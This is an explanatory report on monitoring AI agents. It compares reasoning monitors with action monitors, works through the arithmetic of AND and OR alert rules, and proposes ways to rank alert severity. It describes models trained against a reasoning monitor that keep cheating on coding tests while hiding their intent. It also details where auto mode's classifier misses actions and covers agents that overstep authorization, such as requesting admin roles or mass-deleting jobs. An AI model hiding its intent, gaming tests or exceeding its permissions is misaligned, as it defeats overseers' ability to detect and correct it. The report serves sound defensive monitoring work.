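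One proposed explanation is that more capable models need to write less down. Another is that Astra may use a looped design, which passes text through the same layers several times and so allows more computation per written word. Wang and colleagues tested the looping explanation on small open models. When told to conceal their reasons, models that looped more were harder to monitor on three of eight tasks, but looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. The design alone probably doesn't explain the decline. Whatever the cause, a developer needs to measure the catch rate again for each new model.

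### How training can teach concealment

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warns that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" makes it hide its intent without stopping most of the misbehavior. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks and rewarded it only if its code passed the tests and its reasoning did not trigger a monitor. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but it still cheated often. The monitor's catch rate fell to nearly zero, whereas it rose to nearly 100% for the model without the penalty. The researchers knew about the hidden cheating only because they had designed the tasks so that software could detect it, and a developer relying on the monitor alone would have seen almost no cheating.

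The damage may depend on how broad the pressure is. When Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that revealed little about its later actions, monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the model wrote far less. When they penalized only three specific topics, it declined slightly in one of their 13 evaluations. They suspect that the penalized topics seldom came up in training, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

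Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. Anthropic discovered that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the chain of thought. This was among the problems that led it to freeze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026. OpenAI had a similar accident and investigated the consequences. The safety organization Redwood Research examined that investigation in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's evidence relieved about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

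Even if developers use a reasoning monitor only to find and repair flaws in training tasks, training may reinforce whatever cheating the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. In practice, developers should keep a reasoning monitor's scores out of the training reward. Penalizing harmful actions is less risky because if the agent switches to another harmful action, its reasoning may still reveal this. However, Guan and colleagues note that training pressure on a model's outputs sometimes affects its reasoning too.

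### Are the two approaches complementary?

Anthropic argues that monitoring a model's reasoning and monitoring its actions complement each other. If a model conceals its reasoning, its actions may still break a block rule, and if its actions look harmless, its reasoning may reveal the plan. This argument is sound but incomplete, because two monitors complement each other only to the extent that they miss different things, and Anthropic did not measure this.

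The OpenAI training run offers a partial test. Baker and colleagues found that the monitor with access to the reasoning caught almost everything the action-only monitor caught, and much more, so running the action-only monitor alongside it would have added almost nothing. Since both monitors saw the same actions, the result also suggests that reading the reasoning rarely led the monitor to dismiss a correct alert, at least while the model was cheating openly.

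The opposite happened after training penalized the model for revealing its intent in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost nothing, even though the model was making crude changes to the tests that anyone looking at its actions could have seen. Action signals added very little when the reasoning revealed the model's intent, but they would have been indispensable after it stopped doing so. An average catch rate on today's models will therefore understate the value of an action monitor, which also protects against the reasoning becoming uninformative later.

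Trębacz and colleagues state that OpenAI's reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, and that this risk requires other methods, including monitoring the chain of thought. We don't yet know how often the two kinds of monitor fail together on current agents. Guan and colleagues leave that question, and how to combine the monitors, to future work.

Until someone measures it, there is a good case for keeping two scores, one for the user's messages and the agent's commands and another for the agent's reasoning. If a monitor combines everything into one score, a persuasive excuse in the reasoning can lower the score of a dangerous action. With separate scores, a developer can let suspicious reasoning raise an alert without letting innocent-looking reasoning cancel one.

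A hypothetical example shows why flags and clean results should be treated differently. Suppose a reasoning monitor flags 80% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. The other 20% of harmful runs and 95% of harmless ones come back clean, so a clean result cuts the odds of harm to about a fifth (0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21). But if the model has learned to conceal its intent, the monitor may flag only 5% of the harmful runs as well. A clean result is then equally common in both groups and provides no evidence about harm. A developer who still relied on it would underestimate the odds of harm fivefold for the most worrying kind of agent. A flag is safer to act on because a reviewer can read the flagged passage and judge whether it describes a harmful plan.

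An innocent explanation in the agent's reasoning can still help a reviewer close an alert, but only if something the agent did not write confirms it. For example, if the agent writes that a job number came from a search of the user's own jobs, the reviewer can check the search results.

A monitor that must approve each action before it runs has to be quick and use little compute, which favors small models and short transcripts, but Howe and Carroll found small models the easiest to mislead. A later review can use a stronger model and all the evidence. It is therefore reasonable, in everyday work, that blocking monitors currently ignore the reasoning and later reviews include it. For security tests of models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic now advises outside evaluators to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity together as the test runs, and to end the test if the model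 goes beyond its permitted scope. A needless stop in such a test wastes one run, while a missed escape can reach other people's computers. In everyday work, letting either score raise an alert is more disruptive, since it gives every harmless action two chances to be flagged.

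## What happens to misses and false alarms when both signals must agree?

Banks often write monitoring rules that raise an alert only when several conditions hold at once. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find accounts that money just passes through. It flags a customer if the money going out is within 10% of the money coming in and the two together exceed $1,242, the median for active customers. The rule flags 2.5% of the 195,789 customers in the paper's synthetic dataset from Scotiabank.

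The volume condition alone would flag half of all active customers, because its threshold is the median. The 10% condition alone would flag trivial accounts, such as one that takes in $60 and sends out $58. Requiring both is much more selective, but a launderer can escape detection by not meeting just one of them. Someone who forwards $8,000 of every $9,000 received leaves a gap of 11% and raises no flag.

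A rule like this, which raises an alert only when all its conditions hold, is called a conjunctive rule, or AND rule. Yang and colleagues use seven other red flags, such as two or more cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000. A bank that reviews every customer with at least one red flag combines the flags with an OR rule. Each of the eight flags covers between 0.5% and 9.5% of customers, but together they could cover as many as 24.9% if they overlapped as little as their definitions allow. A developer with an intent signal and an action signal can likewise raise an alert when both flag an action or when either does.

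### Error rates of AND and OR rules

An AND rule misses a harmful action if either signal misses it, and an OR rule misses it only if both do. For false alarms it is the other way around. Let m₁ and f₁ be the miss rate and false-alarm rate of the intent signal, and m₂ and f₂ those of the action signal. If the two signals make their errors independently, the combined rates are:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
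|---|---|---|
| AND | m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ | f₁f₂ |
| OR | m₁m₂ | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ |

If the two signals are independent, the AND rule's miss rate is roughly the sum of the signals' separate miss rates, and its false alarm rate is the product of their separate false alarm rates. The OR rule does the opposite, multiplying the miss rates and roughly adding the false alarm rates. Independent here means that, among harmful actions, whether one signal raised a flag gives no information about whether the other did, and that the same holds among harmless actions.

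Doctors face the same choice when they combine two tests for a disease. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, count 16 ways to turn two yes-or-no results into one. If each test does better than guessing, only three are worth using: AND, OR and one of the tests on its own. They also point out that the second test is often unnecessary. Under an AND rule it matters only when the first test is positive, so a developer can run a fast monitor on everything and a slow one only on what the first flags, with the same final error rates as running both on everything.

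The first section's example had one million actions, 100 of them harmful. Suppose the intent signal catches 80% of harmful actions and flags 2% of harmless ones, while the action signal catches 90% and flags 5%. These figures are invented, but other plausible figures would give a similar contrast between the rules.

| Rule | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent signal alone | 80 | 20,000 | 0.4% |
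| Action signal alone | 90 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| AND | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| OR | 98 | 69,000 | 0.1% |

Compared with the intent signal alone, the AND rule misses eight more harmful actions and raises 19,000 fewer false alarms. The OR rule misses almost nothing, but only one alert in about 700 is genuine. Moving from AND to OR catches 26 more harmful actions but adds about 2,600 false alarms for each one. That could be acceptable if a false alarm only makes an agent retry, but not if a person has to review every alert.

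### Likelihood ratios and weighted scores

AND and OR rules give the two signals equal weight, whereas a likelihood ratio measures how much evidence each one provides. For a flag, the ratio is the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.80/0.02 = 40 for the intent signal and 0.90/0.05 = 18 for the action signal. For a clean result, the ratio is below 1, at 0.20/0.98 ≈ 0.20 for the intent signal and 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.11 for the action signal. Multiplying the prior odds of harm, here about 1 to 10,000, by a signal's ratio gives the new odds. If the signals are independent, multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives the odds after both results.

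| Intent signal | Action signal | Combined ratio | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 720 | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Flag | Clean | 4.2 | 8 | 19,000 | 0.04% |
| Clean | Flag | 3.7 | 18 | 49,000 | 0.04% |
| Clean | Clean | 0.02 | 2 | 931,000 | 0.0002% |

When just one signal flags an action, the odds of harm rise only about fourfold, because the other signal's clean result cancels most of the flag's effect. Whether such an action deserves an alert depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If missing a harmful action is 1,000 times as bad as raising a false alarm, an alert is worthwhile only when the odds of harm are higher than 1 to 1,000, which here requires both signals to flag. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, a flag from either signal is enough, so the best rule is OR.

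A weighted score applies this by adding the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, and raising an alert when the total exceeds a threshold. Weighting achieves little when both signals give only a yes or a no, because the score can take just four values, one for each row of the table. Moving the threshold then only switches between requiring both signals (AND), using the intent signal alone, and accepting either signal (OR).

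Weights become useful when a signal is graded. Suppose the action monitor can distinguish wiping a production database from deleting a temporary folder, and commands that wipe production databases are 5,000 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. A clean intent result cuts that ratio to about 1,000, which is still stronger evidence than two ordinary flags. A weighted score would raise an alert, but an AND rule would not, because the intent monitor did not flag the action.

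Developers can also estimate the weights from past cases. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists logistic regression among the suitable methods, but notes that it normally requires the results of every test for every case. A developer who runs the second monitor only on actions the first one flags will not have its results for the rest, but can solve this by also running both monitors on a random sample of ordinary actions.

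The exact formula for combining signals may matter less than having two good ones. Yang and colleagues had a language model estimate two probabilities for each bank customer: that the customer's occupation was high-risk, and that the customer was high-risk overall. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random high-risk customer above a random other customer. The occupation estimate alone scored 84.0% and the overall estimate 89.7%. Multiplying the two scored 92.3%, averaging them 92.1%, and a graded version of the OR rule 91.9%. The only combination that did clearly worse, at 90.3%, gave the weaker estimate three times the weight of the stronger one.

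Some of this robustness comes from the task. Yang and colleagues ranked customers by graded scores, so a low score on one question only lowered a customer's position, whereas a strict AND rule would exclude the customer. The data were also synthetic, and the "high-risk" labels were the bank's ratings, not confirmed cases of laundering.

### When both signals raise the same false alarms

The AND rule's figure of 1,000 false alarms assumes that the two signals' false alarms are independent, which is probably wrong for agents. For example, an engineer might type "ship it" before a routine deployment to production. Both signals would raise a false alarm, the intent signal because such a terse request looks like weak authorization, and the action signal because changing a live system looks dangerous.

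With a correlation of r between the two signals' false alarms, the share of harmless actions that both flag is

f₁f₂ + r√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

For r = 0.3, the probability that a harmless action triggers both signals is 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.0305, or about 1.0%. The AND rule now raises about 10,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, and its precision drops from 6.7% to 0.7%. A weighted score that multiplied the two ratios as if the signals were independent would give two flags a ratio of 720, when the true ratio is now about 71. The OR rule's false alarms fall slightly, to about 60,000, because more harmless actions trigger both signals.

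A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but a realistic one. *ReAP* (2026) reports how often two robot alarms coincide, one that predicts failure from the robot's planned actions and one that looks for visible signs of failure. In 75 successful runs of one robot model, the first alarm went off 13 times and the second 14 times. Independent alarms would have coincided in about two or three runs, but these coincided in six, which is a correlation of about 0.32. The alarms were correlated even though they had different inputs, but six runs is a small number, and robots aren't software agents.

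Fanshawe and colleagues explain that correlation between the catches has the opposite effect. If both signals tend to catch the same harmful actions, the AND rule catches more of them than it would if the signals were independent, and the OR rule catches fewer. The robot alarms also overlapped in the failed runs. Both went off in 41 of the 75, compared with about 35 expected if they were independent, and at least one went off in 62.

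A developer can check the overlap in false alarms without labeling anything. Nearly all ordinary actions are harmless, so the share of traffic that both signals flag is almost exactly the AND rule's false-alarm rate. In the example above, both signals would flag about 10 of 10,000 sampled actions if their false alarms were independent, and about 100 if the correlation were 0.3. Measuring the overlap in catches is much harder because it requires known harmful actions.

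### When one signal misses a whole kind of harm

An intent signal's average catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of harm. *Intent Contracts* (2026) notes that an agent can exceed what the user authorized without wanting to cause harm. A monitor that looks for hostile reasoning will usually find none behind these overeager actions. Suppose the intent signal catches only 20% of them, while the action signal still catches 90%. The AND rule then catches 0.20 × 0.90, or 18%. If half of the 100 harmful actions were overeager, the rule would catch 45 in total instead of 72.

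Even a perfect action signal would raise the AND rule's catch rate for overeager actions only from 18% to 20%, because an AND rule can never catch more than its weaker signal does, regardless of how the two signals' errors correlate. With the current action signal, the OR rule would catch 92% of the same actions.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused 143. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to object would have stopped 137 commands, or 13%. Blocking a command when either objected would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

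An OR rule has a matching weakness, because it keeps all the false alarms of its worse signal. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,215 access requests, 448 of which the applicable policy forbade. The best reviewer wrongly approved one request and refused 10 lawful ones. Letting a second model block requests too stopped the one wrong approval but refused another 171 lawful requests. When the best reviewer was instead added to a weak one, wrong approvals fell from 261 to one, and the pair refused only eight more lawful requests than the weak reviewer alone.

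More than a third of those requests were forbidden. In ordinary agent traffic, where almost everything is legitimate, the extra refusals would matter even more. A second signal is therefore worth adding to an OR rule only if it catches harm that the first misses and raises few false alarms of its own.

### Auto mode's two stages

Auto mode uses an AND rule in practice, because it blocks an action only if both the classifier's quick first stage and its slower second stage flag it. Anthropic measured the first stage alone and both stages together.

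| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Requiring both signals to agree sharply reduces false alarms but increases misses, as expected from the arithmetic. The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data leaks. In the example with a million actions, adding the second stage would prevent 81,000 false alarms and let through about 10 more harmful actions. The 11% is uncertain because it represents only five or six real actions.

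The two stages are not independent signals, however, because they receive the same user messages and tool calls, and their prompts differ only in the final instruction. The second stage corrects hasty judgments but adds no new evidence. It also can't catch an action that the first stage has let through, so even a perfect second stage would leave the miss rate for overeager actions at 6.6%.

The classifier itself applies another AND rule. For most kinds of danger, it blocks an action only if the action matches a block rule and the user has not authorized it. The second condition caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. In those cases, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had authorized the action. Sometimes it treated the user's approval of one earlier, similar action as standing permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's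 prompt, but every version it tried made the classifier worse overall.

One remedy is to drop the consent condition for actions where a mistake would do the most harm, as auto mode does with its hard rule against data exfiltration. The classifier will then also block some transfers that the user wants, and the user will have to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Consent is hardest to judge when the request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the permitted scope. It blocked the other 29.7%, but it also blocked 31.9% of the actions that were within scope, so on these tasks a block provided practically no evidence that an action was out of bounds. An AND rule that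 includes such a signal misses most of the violations the other signal would catch alone, without improving precision.

The miss rate for the whole system was higher still, at 81.0%, because more than a third of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also date from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

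### Harm that the command does not show

Anthropic's finding about consent may not apply to every kind of miss. The 52 overeager actions in the sample came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the sample probably contains few actions whose danger was hidden.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested the hidden kind. In each of their 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. In one task, the user asks for a database migration with the command "make migrate," and the command also drops three tables. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval system at all. (Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model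 as the classifier, so Anthropic's own might do somewhat better.)

In these tasks the classifier was right about consent, since the user had asked for exactly that command, but it lacked information about the command's effect. Being stricter didn't solve the problem either. When Wu and colleagues gave their own approver the full conversation without information about effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

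They then ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and showed the approver what had changed. Harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. Asking a model to predict the effects instead reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but left false blocks at 61.8%. Only the observed effects reduced both kinds of error. Switching from AND to OR or moving a threshold cannot do that with the same two signals.

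The benefit was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, where harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% when Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with their system. Trial runs also can't reverse anything that leaves the isolated copy, so the system has to cut off the network. A malicious tool could detect the trial and behave well until it ends.

Anthropic has had some success with a simpler version of the same idea. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic did not report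 the effect on false alarms.

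## How should the two signals set an alert's severity?

An alert's severity determines who reviews it and how quickly. A developer with an action score and an intent score has to combine the two into one ranking. Simple methods such as adding or multiplying the scores can rank a dangerous alert the same as a harmless one. Combining them is difficult partly because a single severity score often mixes three quantities: how bad the harm would be, how likely the alert is to be right, and how blameworthy the behavior looks.

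### Harm, confidence and blame

Three actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic show how these quantities can differ. In one session, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user asked for read-only billing access, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control of the account. In the third, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.

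Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests malice in the three cases, so a score based on blame would be low for all of them. The harm differs a great deal. The mass kill would have destroyed work immediately. The administrative role would have done no damage by itself, but it would have made almost any later damage possible. The harm from the published report depends on its contents, which may be unavailable to a monitor even when the report's destination is clear.

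The three quantities also inform different decisions. Harm determines how fast someone has to act, especially if the damage is irreversible. Confidence determines how much checking they should do first. Blame mostly determines who should investigate. If an agent was careless, an engineer can narrow its permissions, but if it was deceptive, researchers need to examine the model, and every other session running that model becomes a concern. A reviewer who sees only "6 out of 10" can't make these decisions well, because a minor harm that is likely and a severe harm that is unlikely could both get that score.

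### Anthropic's audit with two scales

Anthropic's audit of flagged sessions graded harm and authorization separately, each on a scale from 0 to 10. On the harm scale, 0 meant a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The authorization scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

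When users approved actions manually, 6.3% of sessions contained an action that scored 7 or more for harm and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages describe only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. They don't show how common serious harm is across all sessions, or even which mode has more of it. If, for example, the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, it would have caught serious unrequested harm in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making the rate higher in auto mode. Anthropic did not publish the real flagging rates.

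Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so manual sessions may have had access to more production systems. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence that auto mode catches more dangerous commands, because it showed the testers and the classifier the same ones.

The audit's design is more useful here than its result. Because each session had two grades, Anthropic could count serious harm that nobody had asked for, and could have used the same data to count serious harm that users did ask for. A single blended score would not have allowed either count. Counting only unrequested harm suits an audit of overreaching agents, but it would be a poor rule for alerts. If an employee explicitly told an agent to leak the company's source code, the leak would score 10 for harm but be excluded because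 the employee had asked for it.

### Why multiplying ranks can misorder risks

Many organizations combine two ratings with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a priority in each cell. The priority often comes from multiplying the two ranks. This is a problem because ranks are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. A harm score of 6 is worse than a 3, but not necessarily twice as bad.

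*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example with two oil leaks. A car leaks half a liter every week, and a plane leaks 100 liters every half year. On Krisper's four-point scales the car gets a 2 for impact and a 3 for frequency, and the plane gets a 4 and a 1. Multiplying gives the car 6 and the plane 4, so the car looks worse. Over a year, though, the plane leaks 200 liters and the car only 26. (Krisper puts the car at about 100 liters, but half a liter a week comes to 26, which makes the misordering worse.)

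Multiplying liters per leak by leaks per year gives liters per year, which is the quantity of interest. But once ranks have replaced the measured quantities, multiplying the ranks can put risks in the wrong order. If each step on both scales stood for a tenfold increase, the ranks should be added, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. Ranks of 1 and 6 would then be ten times as serious as ranks of 3 and 3, even though the first pair's product is 6 and the second's is 9.

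Multiplying the two scores also causes a problem when the scales start at zero, because a zero on either one makes the severity zero regardless of the other. Both of Anthropic's scales start at zero. If a developer reversed the second scale, so that 0 meant "explicitly requested," and multiplied it by harm, deleting every customer record on request would get a severity of 0.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) makes the best-known case against these grids. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. They also give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression. When more severe events tend to be rarer, a matrix can do worse than ranking at random.

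*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) gives the counterexample behind this last claim. It uses a two-by-two grid that rates risk as high if frequency and severity are both high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose frequency and severity are measured from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so the grid rates it low, and its real risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05, so the grid rates it medium, but its real risk is only 0.035. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a smaller real risk than every low one.

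Vatanpour and colleagues then tried a matrix on real data about 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, where frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The matrix ordered the real infections acceptably, although its "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk. It misordered infections only after the researchers added invented ones that fitted the same trend. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, ranked above a real virus with a risk of 10 according to the fitted formula. The researchers concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

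Harm and intent scores for agents could easily be negatively correlated too. Auto mode allows most kinds of dangerous operations only if the user specifically asked for them. If that works, the most destructive actions that run will tend to be the ones with the clearest authorization. Developers can therefore expect many alerts with one high score and one low score, the cases a matrix handles worst.

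### What the OWASP score measures

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system designed for AI agents. Version 0.8 starts from the CVSS score, the standard 0-to-10 rating of how serious a software vulnerability is, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

score = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M

B is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, such as the agent's autonomy, its tools and its memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.5 if the danger is only theoretical. M is 1 without effective safeguards and falls to 0.67 with strong ones.

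In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The vulnerability has a CVSS score of 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5. The increase is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which raises the score to 7.1 and the rating from low to high. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, since its capabilities account for most of the score.

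The formula compresses the range of scores. The CVSS scores in OWASP's ten examples run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, but the final scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical and three high. The final scores are high partly because the examples assume no effective safeguards. With strong safeguards, however, no score can exceed 6.7. Even a vulnerability that gives an attacker complete control then rates as medium at most, so the score can't distinguish it from a modest danger.

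OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal and tells users not to average them and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent. The formula nevertheless adds up ten ordinal ratings to produce each score.

None of the ten factors concerns intent or authorization, because the system rates vulnerabilities in an agent's design rather than single actions. It could help a developer decide which agents to watch most closely, but it can't rank two alerts from the same agent when the user asked for only one of the actions.

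### Five cases scored four ways

The scores, tiers and cutoffs in the scheme below are invented for illustration. Both scores run from 0 to 10. The harm score follows Anthropic's scale. The intent score is the higher of two ratings, one for how far the action goes beyond what the user authorized and one for how deceptive the agent's reasoning is.

The last column uses a conjunctive rule with single-signal floors. A floor is the lowest tier that one strong signal guarantees, whatever the other signal shows. An alert gets the highest tier whose condition it meets:

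- Critical: both scores are at least 6.
- High: either score is at least 8, or both are at least 4.
- Medium: either score is at least 4.
- No alert: everything else.

| Case | Harm | Intent | Minimum | Sum | Maximum | Rule with floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a scratch file, as requested | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No alert |
| Force-push over shared history, not requested | 7 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 7 | Critical |
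| Search for other credentials after a login error | 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 7 | Medium |
| Trivial edit with deceptive reasoning | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | High |
| Irreversible mass deletion, as ordered | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | High |

The force-push should arguably rank highest, since it damages colleagues' work and nobody agreed to it. The scratch file is the least severe. The order of the other three is debatable, but they all deserve some attention.

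Taking the lower of the two scores is a graded version of an AND rule. It ranks the force-push first but gives the deceptive edit and the mass deletion a 0, the same as the scratch file, so no reviewer would see either. Multiplying the scores does the same.

The force-push also has the highest sum, but the next three cases tie at 9 even though they call for quite different responses. An action with middling scores of 5 and 4 would tie with them. A developer could break the tie by giving harm more weight, but the deceptive edit would then always rank below the mass deletion, however damning the agent's reasoning was.

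Taking the maximum of the two scores moves both extreme cases above the force-push, which then ties with the credential search. The lower score also has no effect, so a mass deletion that nobody ordered, with 9 on both scales, would rank no higher than the one the user ordered.

The rule with floors avoids these errors, as expected, because the cases helped to shape it. It also passes two more general tests. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) require that a warning level never fall when the severity or certainty of a hazard rises. The rule meets the same condition for harm and intent. Krisper describes another of Cox's conditions, that a small change in the inputs should not move a risk from the lowest class to the highest. Under the rule with floors, a one-point change in one score never moves an alert by more than one tier.

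One remaining weakness is that the rule leaves unclear whether to score the harm an agent has done or the harm its access would make possible. The credential search is rated only medium because its harm score reflects what the agent has done so far, which is to read some files. But if the search turns up an administrator's key, the agent could do almost anything with its next command. Scoring that potential harm instead, perhaps as an 8, would move the case straight to critical. Either choice is defensible, but the developer has to specify one, or two graders will score the same search differently.

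The force-push would be ranked too low if the intent score measured malice. An overeager agent that overwrites shared history to finish its task might score 2 for malice, which would drop the alert to medium, below an edit that harmed nothing. Measuring authorization avoids this, but it makes "high intent" weak evidence of blame, so the alert should show the authorization and deception ratings separately.

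Even deleting a scratch file is riskier if the agent found the file than if it recently created it. The default rules that Willison quotes allow an agent to delete local files in the project, but not to irreversibly destroy files that already existed.

### What the floors are for

The floor for harm is needed because a deletion can be unsafe even when the user explicitly orders it. The user may have misread which data the command covers or have no authority over that data, or someone else may be typing. If a deletion is irreversible, the floor is most useful before the command runs, when a monitor can still prompt the user to confirm.

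The floor for intent covers cases closer to structuring, where the action is harmless apart from its purpose. The trivial edit will probably never hurt anyone, but an agent that deceives its user about a small change may do the same about a large one. The alert's severity comes almost entirely from what the edit suggests about later actions, which can't be measured by the harm the edit itself does.

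Auto mode already has one floor for harm, its hard rule against data exfiltration, and organizations can add their own. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, an exception that a developer adds can override an organization's soft rule, because the classifier weighs the two together. For actions that must never run, the guide recommends a separate deny list, which the software applies before the classifier runs. A severity floor should also be applied separately, because a low score elsewhere can cancel a floor that is only one term in a sum.

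Like an OR rule, each floor brings in all the false alarms of its own signal, so its cutoff should be high. Lowering the floors in the illustration from 8 to 5 would rate every moderately risky command that a user had ordered as high, and a busy engineering team might order hundreds of these a day.

### Adding confidence

The illustration leaves out how likely the alert is to be right. A monitor would record a 7 for harm whether it assigned a 90% or a 15% probability to a command overwriting shared history.

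Weather services have a workable method for this. In an example from Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, a forecaster estimates the chance that Sydney will get more than 100, 150 and 200 millimeters of rain in 24 hours. Each estimate falls into one of four probability bands, divided at 10%, 40% and 70%. A grid assigns a warning level to each combination of rainfall threshold and probability band, and the service issues the highest of the three levels. The forecaster gives a 66% chance of more than 100 millimeters, and the result is an orange warning, one level below the top.

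The categories overlap on purpose, so a day with 210 millimeters counts toward all three. Taggart and Wilke show the problem with categories that don't overlap. Suppose a service forecasts separate probabilities for moderate, severe and extreme outcomes, and warns only when one of them reaches 10%. It would not warn if each were 9%, although the chance of at least moderate trouble would be 27%, but it would warn if there were an 11% chance of moderate trouble and no chance of anything worse.

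An agent monitor could estimate the chance that an action causes harm scored at least 4, at least 7, and 10, then give the alert the highest severity tier whose chance passes that tier's cutoff. The cutoff can be lower for the worst harms, so that a 10% chance of losing a production database outranks a 60% chance of a broken test. How low it should be depends on how bad a false alarm would be.

This works better for harm than for intent, because harm can usually be checked. For example, a developer can find out whether the shared history is intact. If monitors report a 30% chance of serious damage for each of a hundred commands and only three cause any, the developer knows that the estimates are too high. But a developer can rarely check whether an agent meant to deceive. A stated 30% chance of deception may therefore be little more than an ordinal rank, which is a good reason not to multiply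 it by other numbers.

### Should the top tier require both signals?

OpenAI monitors the agents its own staff use, and the monitor's highest severity level is meant for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. In five months and tens of millions of coding sessions, no real conversation reached that level. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from deliberate tests by staff.

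The main argument for requiring both signals for a critical alert is that such an alert has drastic consequences. It may wake someone at night or lead the company to suspend a model that thousands of people are using. Staff will respond quickly only if critical alerts are rare and usually right, and requiring both signals helps ensure that. It also makes sense because the most serious conclusion a reviewer might draw is that a model is knowingly working against its users, and neither a destructive command nor a suspicious sentence alone is enough to show that.

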